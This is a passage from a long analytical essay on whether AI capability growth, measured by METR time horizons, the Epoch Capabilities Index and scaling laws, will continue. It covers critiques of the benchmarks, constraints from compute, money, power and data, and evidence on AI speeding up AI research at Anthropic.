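The milder alternatives are harder to tell apart. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to the logarithm of the horizon: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four matched the existing data equally well. The straight line gave an interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for the date when horizons reach 125 years, and the quadratic gave July 2028 to March 2032. Moss also thinks that METR overstates the 80% horizon about tenfold, because it does not model how much tasks of the same length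 vary in difficulty. METR's alternative fits mostly raised that horizon, by up to a factor of two. This disagreement would matter a great deal to an employer deciding what to delegate, but it has less bearing on whether growth has been exponential.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

The second model in Ge and colleagues' paper is more interesting than the first, because it gives a reason for growth to look exponential and then stop. It splits ability in two:

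h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The function b is base ability, which comes from training on text and from ordinary fine-tuning. The function r is reasoning, the skill of working through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI introduced reasoning as an explicit goal of training with o1-preview in September 2024. For models without this skill, r is zero. Each function is a logistic curve over time. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning adds a great deal to a capable base but is useless without it. They put the midpoint of b at 21 November 2024 and the midpoint of r at 6 June 2026.

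A product of this kind can look exponential because multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms. Suppose that one technology raises horizons tenfold over two years and then levels off, and that another does the same, starting as the first slows. On a logarithmic chart, each technology adds a step of the same height, and the overlapping steps form a nearly straight line for as long as new technologies keep arriving. The line goes flat within two years of the last one's arrival.

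Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a tidier case, the product of k equally steep logistic curves with midpoints at α, 2α and so on up to kα:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Before the first midpoint, all k factors grow exponentially, so the product grows like e^(kx). After the first midpoint, one factor is close to its ceiling and only k − 1 still contribute to growth, so the growth rate drops from k to k − 1. It drops again at each midpoint, and after the last one the product is within a factor of four of its final value.

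In this simple case, growth slows at every midpoint, and the line on a logarithmic chart bends down long before the end. METR's line, however, has bent up since 2023. The fitted model can reproduce that because its reasoning term starts late and adds its own growth. So the theorem clearly describes how a series of technologies ends, but it gives little support to the particular history that the paper proposes.

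The errors are little help either. The two-part model scores 204, better than METR's 340 but much worse than the simple logistic. When Ge and colleagues replaced its two S-curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875, which they took as a sign that curves that level off fit better. But when γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version is just a single exponential like METR's, so it could not fit worse than METR's if both were fitted to the same target. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part versions to the passes and fails on individual tasks and computed the error in minutes afterwards, so the 2,875 mostly reflects that mismatch.

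The model has to be tested separately because its curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. METR's early estimates, extended at their original rate, give between four and seven and a half hours for June 2026 on the original tasks. Half of the gain from reasoning is still to come at the reasoning midpoint, so the model's ceiling can be little more than double those figures, or perhaps 10 to 25 hours on the revised tasks. The best public AI models had reached 27 hours by November, on harder tasks, and METR was reporting a doubling time of 3.6 months.

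The fitted version has therefore probably failed too. Its failure is less clear than the simple curve's because the ceiling is a rough estimate, METR has changed its tasks twice, and a logistic curve still climbs steeply in the months after its midpoint. The evidence counts less against the idea behind the model, because Ge and colleagues predict a plateau only if breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning stop coming. Anyone who thinks that another has already arrived can add a third S-curve. Release dates can't be used to predict whether another will arrive, because that depends on what causes breakthroughs.

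### Hours, points and what lies behind them

All these curves have hours on the vertical axis. Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that neither hours nor any other measure of AI capability is suitable for that axis, because none has units of equal size. A rise of one degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of warming at any temperature. If one pupil scores six out of ten on a mathematics test and another scores four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be silly to call her 50% better. Win rates have the same problem. The best chess programs never lose to a human, but few people would conclude that they are infinitely better at chess.

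The main rival to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from about 50 benchmarks into one number per model with this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. On a benchmark with α_b equal to 1, a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 27% is one unit below, and one that scores 88% is two units above. These distances depend only on the choice of σ. Epoch chose σ because it is conventional, but Lewis argues that other S-shaped functions could fit about as well and would space the models differently.

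The scale's zero and the size of its unit are also conventions. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, only because it changed the scale. Jaeho Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the new scale in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is 11% higher than GPT-5's score, but the percentage depends on where the zero is set, so it isn't a measure of how much more capable Astra is.

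On the ECI, progress looks like a fairly straight line that has been steeper since 2024, while METR's time horizons rise faster and faster. The two charts may show the same trend, because METR's formula, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), is the ECI formula with the log of the model's time horizon, h, in place of capability and the log of the task's length, t, in place of difficulty. Suppose four successive models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Each gain in hours is twice the last, but the base-2 logarithms of the horizons are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which increase by the same amount each time.

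Lewis calculates that on METR's tasks, each rise of six percentage points in average score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is. After rescaling, their ability scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than their own improved estimates of the horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability, which would mean that ability has been rising steadily.

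Lewis suggests that the exponential growth comes from how long people take to do tasks. The time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them, and a less able person takes several times as long to do the same task. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff to make the same repairs, but that doesn't mean the staff were ten times as intelligent. If the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, an AI that improves steadily will show exponentially growing time horizons.

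Taking hours literally as a measure of capability also has the odd result that the step from Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at 12, was a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. That step took less than three months.

Employers pay for labour by the hour, so the length of job that someone can hand to an AI has an economic meaning that an index point lacks. But METR itself warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work people can automate, since an AI that needs rescuing half as often may fail in more complicated ways.

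Multiplying the length of a task by a given factor also doesn't always raise its difficulty by the same amount. The jump from 3 minutes to 30 was easy because difficulty barely rises over that range, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the pattern of shorter ones. If difficulty barely rose over some longer range, time horizons would grow quickly with little real improvement in the models, while a sharp rise would make horizons stall even as models kept improving. An extrapolation to tasks that take a working year therefore depends on how difficulty rises beyond 30 hours, which is unknown.

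### Benchmarks built around current models

A benchmark that every model passes or every model fails is useless for ranking them, so designers choose tasks that current models can almost do. METR says it mostly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within a year or two. This is sensible, but it means the benchmarks change along with the models they measure.

Lewis describes two ways this can distort a trend. One is a change in the mix of subjects tested. Since 2024, designers have produced many benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the new reasoning models. An index that includes more and more of these tests will show faster progress than one with a fixed mix of subjects.

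The other is a change in how sharply the tests separate models. If a task has 30 steps and the AI must get every one right, a model that succeeds at 95% of single steps finishes the task 21% of the time, and a model that succeeds at 98% finishes it 55% of the time, though the two score almost the same on a test of single steps. METR's shortest tasks are single steps and its longer ones are chains of steps, so steady improvement could have looked like a sudden speed-up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The ECI formula corrects for this through α_b, but only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shape.

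Both series speed up in 2024. Many people have taken each as confirmation of the other, but Lewis thinks they may share an artefact. His evidence is suggestive, and he doesn't claim more for it. New tests that span a wider range of ability could just as well hide a real acceleration.

The same doubt applies to newer reports of acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) covers METR's estimate for the AECI, a benchmark index that Anthropic uses. METR thought that AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. The estimate is evidence against a plateau in that period, but the figure of 1.9 is meaningful only if a point on the index represented the same amount of progress before October 2025 as after.

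Even the careful revision of January moved the ruler, since METR (2026) had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks.

### The case against METR's tasks, and the reply

Other critics think the data are too poor to support any curve. Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, mainly attacks METR's measurements of how long people take to do the tasks. METR found most of these people through its employees' professional network, and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus a speed bonus that only the fastest person on each task could win, so most of them would earn more by working slowly. In recordings of 50 attempts, METR saw that people doing short tasks spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's error bars don't account for any of this, because METR calculated them as if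 the human times were exact.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main collection, have public solutions. METR has since partly tested this by recalculating horizons without the 15% of its revised task set that is public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. Memorised answers therefore do not explain the trend, although they could matter for a single model.

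The data are thin. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a forum post by shash42, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that decided the rankings in 2025. Because the tasks' topics were public, a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but at METR's rates, paying a programmer to attempt a 160-hour task once costs at least $8,000, and few programmers can spare a month to do it.

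In the January note, METR concedes much of this. Kwa, a main author on the original paper, writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He adds that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and using a screen, and that on one set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price was unrelated to the models' success rates. None of METR's tasks includes a conversation with a person, though an executive's work consists largely of such conversations. A horizon of three years would therefore leave it unclear whether the AI could work with a manager's normal feedback or with none.

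Kwa does stand by the estimated growth rate. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings, so even an error that affects one end of the range more than the other changes the rate little. Witkin's best argument is that specialists would finish the long tasks much faster than METR's recruits did but could save little time on the short ones. Correcting for this would lower the estimated growth rate. If the longest tasks should be three times shorter, the range falls to 11.7 doublings, and the doubling time rises from seven months to eight. If they should be ten times shorter, it rises to a little over nine. Correcting for the time people lost to reading instructions would have the opposite effect, because that time makes up a larger share of short tasks. Removing it would widen the range and raise the estimated growth rate.

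Short stretches of the trend are much less certain. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 six months later, horizons on the revised tasks doubled about every three and a half months. If METR overstated the later horizon by a factor of two, the true doubling time is eight months. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that METR may have misjudged the acceleration of 2025 in this way. The trend since 2019 would hold even with the errors that critics describe, but the recent speed-up may not, and the earliest dates predicted for AI doing executive work depend on it.

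### What "ten times harder" means

The choice of scale doesn't affect the order of the models. Newer frontier models beat older ones whether the chart shows hours, index points or raw scores, and the date on which a model first passes a given test doesn't depend on the scale either. The data also support a rough estimate of pace for one kind of work. The length of the self-contained software tasks that AI can handle, measured by how long they take people, has doubled roughly every four to seven months for years. Timothy Lee calculates that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" (his quotation marks) than GPT-2 could. That number is right as a ratio of human working times, but the data don't show that GPT-5 is 5,400 times as intelligent as GPT-2, or even twice as intelligent.

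This weakens a part of the argument about executives that looked strong. If difficulty is measured in hours, underestimating the job tenfold adds only 3.3 doublings to the wait. On an index where progress is a straight line, the mistake is measured in points, and if executive work lies 40 points above today's models instead of 20, the wait is twice as long. Both charts describe the same models, and the true wait is the same on either. But the choice of chart affects how large a mistake seems reasonable to allow for, and no one has measured where executive work lies on either scale.

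## What drives the growth and what could slow it

The curves that fit METR's data so far give different forecasts, so more curve fitting won't settle how long the growth will last, but evidence about its causes might. Developers put computation, data, money and researchers' time into each new model. The continuation premise holds only if those inputs keep growing or developers get more out of them.

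### Scaling laws

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Researchers call its error the loss. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to whatever text actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the computation, data and model size used in training. Jared Kaplan and others published the best-known one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

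L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, C is the training computation and C₀ is a constant. The exponent α is about 0.05. Increasing the computation tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss requires about a million times (2^20) as much computation.

Exponential growth in computation therefore yields only steady gains. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Under the 2020 formula, that lowers the loss by about 7% a year, and each year's reduction requires four times as much computation as the last.

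The formula leaves out something that matters at large scale. Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of computation can bring the loss to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the floor, and only the loss above it shrinks. Suppose the loss is 2, the floor is 1 and the true exponent is 0.1. Ten times the computation reduces the part above the floor from 1 to 0.79 and the total from 2 to 1.79, a cut of 10%. Ignoring the floor would give an exponent of just under 0.05, about half the true value. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that such errors can easily exceed a factor of two in practice. That paper also found scaling laws nearly as regular in models that learned to predict random walks, so the pattern does not depend on anything special about human language. The pattern is still empirical, and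 its slope can differ between ranges of scale.

The 2020 paper also recommended how to use a larger computing budget. Model size should grow as C^0.71, where C is the amount of computation, so a developer with ten times the computation would make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text. Kaplan and his co-authors noticed that this could not continue indefinitely. The data grew so slowly that two of their own formulas contradicted each other at sizes far beyond those they had studied.

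In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe after finding that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computation, a developer should train a model 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much text. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion adjustable numbers, outperformed the older Gopher, which had 280 billion and used a similar amount of computation on far less text. The new recipe gave developers a better model for the same money, but it did not remove the diminishing returns, and it made text scarcer.

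### Small falls in loss, large gains in use

A model's usefulness can rise a lot while its loss falls only a little. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, measured on code that the models had not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, a total drop of 23%.

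One reason for the growth is that small reductions in the error rate at each step compound over the many steps of a proof or a program. Another is that an assistant saves little time if every line needs checking, but becomes worth paying for once checking its work takes less effort than doing the work.

Benchmark scores show the same pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models gained a steady 0.55 units a year, in the scale's original units. A gain of one unit went with a time horizon about 40 times longer, so a year's gain went with a horizon about 7.6 times longer.

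Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. It is impossible to tell from a loss which capabilities those would be, and no one knows at what loss, if any, a model starts to choose good strategies for a firm.

### Where the recent growth came from

Better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, so researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between an older and a newer model as the factor by which a team would have had to increase the older model's computation to match the newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt. If the newer model used twice the computation, and its algorithms needed half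 as much for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly rates: computation per dollar improves 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. They round the product, 11.25, down to ten.

The rate of improvement in algorithms is the least certain of these. Analysts can estimate it by comparing the computation used to make equally capable models released at different times. Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other estimates, which range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. Over five years, the gain would be about eightfold at the lowest rate and 100,000-fold at the highest.

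If the sixfold estimate is right, algorithms have contributed more than hardware, since sixfold growth is 2.6 doublings a year and fourfold growth is two. Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their computation have typically been too high. Estimates of algorithmic progress from public data may therefore be too low, because they credit computation with gains that came from algorithms.

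Better algorithms make the growth less dependent on ever larger training runs, but researchers still need computers to run the experiments that produce those algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

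Reinforcement learning after pretraining has also produced large gains, which pretraining loss does not measure at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists losses alongside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The two companies each measure loss on their own code, so losses can be compared only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
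|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Epoch AI fitted eight growth curves to each of four measures of capability and found that three of the measures had accelerated. Reasoning models, which developers train heavily by reinforcement learning, seem to be the cause, since their trend is two to three times faster than other models'. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, although the two have the same pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3 despite having the lowest loss of the OpenAI models in the table. The gains are probably largest where a computer can check the answer.

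Pretraining progress also sped up in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. Getting from GPT-4.5's loss to the mathematics model's 0.76 would take more than five years at the old rate and nine months at the new one. The series has only 13 models and comes from one company's code, so the exact ratio of seven is unreliable, but a break that large is hard to explain as noise.

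### A slowdown that has not arrived

In early 2026, one forecaster expected, with good reason, that progress would slow later that year or in 2027. When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total cost by only 9%. Once it takes up half the budget, the same increase makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. On this reasoning, the fast growth since 2024 was a one-off gain from scaling up reinforcement learning while it was cheap, and growth would return to its earlier pace once it no longer was.

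The slowdown did not come in 2026. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is shorter than the one it reported in January, though METR used different tasks to measure it. The AECI has risen faster since October 2025 than it did before. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning does not affect, began to fall much faster around the time the forecaster expected the slowdown to start.

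The forecast also covers 2027, which is still to come, and the mechanism it proposes may be right. Gains from reinforcement learning could have slowed while better pretraining compensated. Separating the two effects would require monthly figures for each company's spending on reinforcement learning. The mistake was to infer that overall progress would slow because one source of gains would run out, which follows only if no other source replaces it. The two-part curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data had the same problem.

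### Money, chips, electricity and data

If spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be nearly a hundred times larger after five years, and a company that now spends $10 billion a year on computing would need almost $1 trillion a year. Sales have so far grown fast enough to support this. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Eightfold growth can't last long, because it would turn $50 billion of annual sales into $26 trillion in three years, most of the yearly output of the United States.

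If spending stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving as before, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. Assuming that doublings of the time horizon keep pace with doublings of effective compute, METR's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to roughly 5.8. Growth would still be exponential, and fast by the standards of any other industry. The true slowdown would probably be larger, because fewer computers would also mean fewer experiments to improve algorithms.

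The total capacity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to a 2026 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the power needed for each calculation falls by a third every year, as the price does, total demand for power grows 2.2-fold a year, or about fiftyfold in five years. Power stations and grid connections take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues say the likely constraints on computation are power, capital and the growth of the wider economy. Genewein and colleagues find it plausible that investment in energy and data centres will sustain the trend until the end of the decade, producing a thousandfold gain in effective compute. They think it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then.

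Data may run short sooner. Under Hoffmann's recipe, fourfold annual growth in computation requires twice as much text each year, but the amount people write doesn't double every year. Many improvements in algorithms postpone the problem by letting a model learn more from the same text. Genewein and colleagues also expect models to train on data from their own actions, in simulations and in the real world. For example, a model can generate a million attempts at a programming problem and learn from the ones that work. This approach helps least with the rare decisions that Armour and Eidenmüller had in mind, such as mergers, because a model can't try a million of them and it can take ten years to see whether one was wise.

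AI would keep getting cheaper to use even if the most capable models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed job falls at least fourfold a year from better hardware and algorithms alone. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Any firm could then afford to use AI for the routine parts of an executive's day, but lower prices would not help with decisions that no existing model makes well, however much computation it uses.

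### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

All of this treats the inputs as coming from outside. If AI also helps to improve AI, capability becomes an input to its own growth, and the growth may change shape. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the possible shapes as equations for dA/dt, the speed at which capability A is rising:

- Exponential: dA/dt = kA
- Logistic: dA/dt = kA − kA²/K
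- Hyperbolic: dA/dt = kA^r, with r greater than 1

In exponential growth, doubling capability, A, doubles the speed of growth. The logistic equation subtracts a term that is tiny at first but increases with A, until growth stops at the ceiling K. In hyperbolic growth, doubling A more than doubles the speed. For r = 2, where the speed is kA², the solution is A₀/(1 − kA₀t), where A₀ is the starting value, and it goes to infinity at the finite time 1/(kA₀).

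The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first doubling takes a year, A starts at 1, the logistic ceiling is 16, and r is 2.

| Rise in A | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 to 4 | 12 | 13.3 | 6 |
| 4 to 8 | 12 | 17.3 | 3 |
| 8 to 16 | 12 | never | 1.5 |

After two doublings, the logistic curve is only about six weeks behind the exponential. But its ceiling is just two doublings higher, and the curve approaches that ceiling without ever reaching it.

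Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, though a hyperbola could still describe several years well. He adds that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time between generations of AI shrinks towards zero, a condition that most models of growth leave out. Each generation takes time because someone has to train and test the new model before it can help build the next. If that always took at least a month, growth could be faster than exponential for a while, but capability could not become infinite at a finite date.

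*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes this delay and allows for gains that never make it through the development process. If a better model sits unused for six months, or its suggestions wait for someone to review them, it speeds up the development of its successor less than its test scores would imply.

### How AI speeds up AI research

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: greater capability provides more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces greater capability. Whether the loop strengthens or fades depends on these links.

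More capable AI has clearly supplied some of the labour for AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that the figure still implies that researchers' output more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree.

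This link fails if AI can do only part of the job. If AI instantly did the tasks that fill 80% of a researcher's week, the researcher could finish at most five times as much, because the other 20% would take as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the remaining part may be "taste", the ability to choose which ideas are worth trying. METR saw a weakness of this kind in Claude Mythos 5, which chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

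More labour may also fail to raise total effort, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Under one formula, ten times the labour with the same computers gives 3.5 times the progress, and extra labour always adds some progress. If labour and experiments are instead needed together, like drivers and lorries, the scarcer one limits progress, and beyond some point extra labour adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues report one attempt to measure which description fits AI research better, but its results were inconclusive.

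The last link weakens as ideas become harder to find. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed an ever larger research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of effort. The leading companies' staff and chips have roughly tripled each year. If effort grows at that rate, the return is 1.0 when efficiency also triples each year, 1.6 when it grows sixfold and 2.1 when it grows tenfold. Estimates of the loop's strength therefore depend on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress.

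Progress can also come in spurts, because some improvements have limits. If software uses chips at half their maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. If two steps in training each account for half the cost, making one free only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can easily check an improvement, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models.

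Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of these links to find out whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in human labour or computation. For that, the product must exceed one, which means that a one-point gain in capability on the Epoch index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% and fourfold at 15%. By what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, the loop was therefore adding to growth in September 2026 but could not sustain an acceleration by itself. They also think the percentage gain per point has been rising.

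### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had better data than that. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, headcount, training computation and the scores of released and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

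METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is the AECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

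Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the investigators were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the current acceleration. They tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They saw no strong bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which matter more for future growth than the past year's speed does. Readers have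 to take METR's word that there are none, and METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

There are still reasons to believe the company. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The company is unlikely to have given METR access if it wanted to hide rapid automation. If it wanted to exaggerate the automation, removing the best evidence made the claim much less convincing.

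Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much more. Growth in training computation accounts for part of the progress and did not speed up, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments are equally important, labour had to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Cotra considers her estimate very uncertain.

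Tadepalli disputes how much of the gain is due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computers for experiments. If labour and research computation rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain under his formula. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, in line with his conclusion that its share is under half. METR's confidence about training computation doesn't resolve his objection, which concerns computation for experiments. One could reply that AI also caused the extra purchases. Even so, an acceleration that needs new computers at every step will reach the limits on money, chips and power much sooner than one that depends on better ideas.

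Davidson concludes from METR's findings that capability is turning into research labour much faster than he had thought, but that the return on research effort looks only slightly better than before. He thinks the doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computation stops extra labour from helping at all, though computation could still become the bottleneck later. Once AI does all of the research, he thinks the loop "could go either way". Even if the loop fades, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

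### What a change of pace does to the date

The harder version of the earlier extrapolation required 18.5 more doublings of the time horizon, which would take until the middle of 2032 at a constant pace. The date moves to the middle of 2029 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and to 2041 if each takes 10% longer.

Neither the theory nor METR's assessment is enough to choose between those dates. The equations give the conditions under which progress speeds up or slows down, and they show that an AI able to do all AI research would not necessarily set off an explosion, contrary to a common assumption. Whether it would depends on the strength of each link, which has to be estimated from data. METR's data cover one company for about a year, at the scale of computation it had then. They make a slowdown in the next few months less likely, but the links could weaken at the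 next scale. Because its revenue was growing, Anthropic also did not have to face the shortage of money that would test the loop.

The loop could also speed up without making AI any better at running a firm. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve AI research from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs, and only the first kind feeds back into AI progress. Progress could accelerate in programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, but barely speed up in practical fields, which have less data to learn from. The researchers accept that gains may eventually spread to those fields, and AI research offers one route. An AI that ran all of Anthropic's research would have to decide which projects should get scarce computers, and Mintzberg considered allocating resources one of an executive's central tasks. But a laboratory can often find out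 within weeks whether an experiment was worth the computing power it used, much sooner than a firm can judge a merger.

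## Tests of unfamiliar problems and of judgement

Faster progress in programming and mathematics will help with executive work only if models are also gaining the general abilities that narrow systems lacked. The systems Armour and Eidenmüller described needed many past cases that resembled the new one, and someone to specify the right answers. Researchers have since built controlled tests of both weaknesses. Some put a model in an unfamiliar situation with a clear definition of success. Others test judgement, which means choosing well when there is no quick or clear way to check the choice.

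### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns in a new setting, which is how Chollet, who helped to design it, defines intelligence. As *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains, each "environment" is a small video game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On every turn the player sees the grid and takes one action. The controls are at most five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

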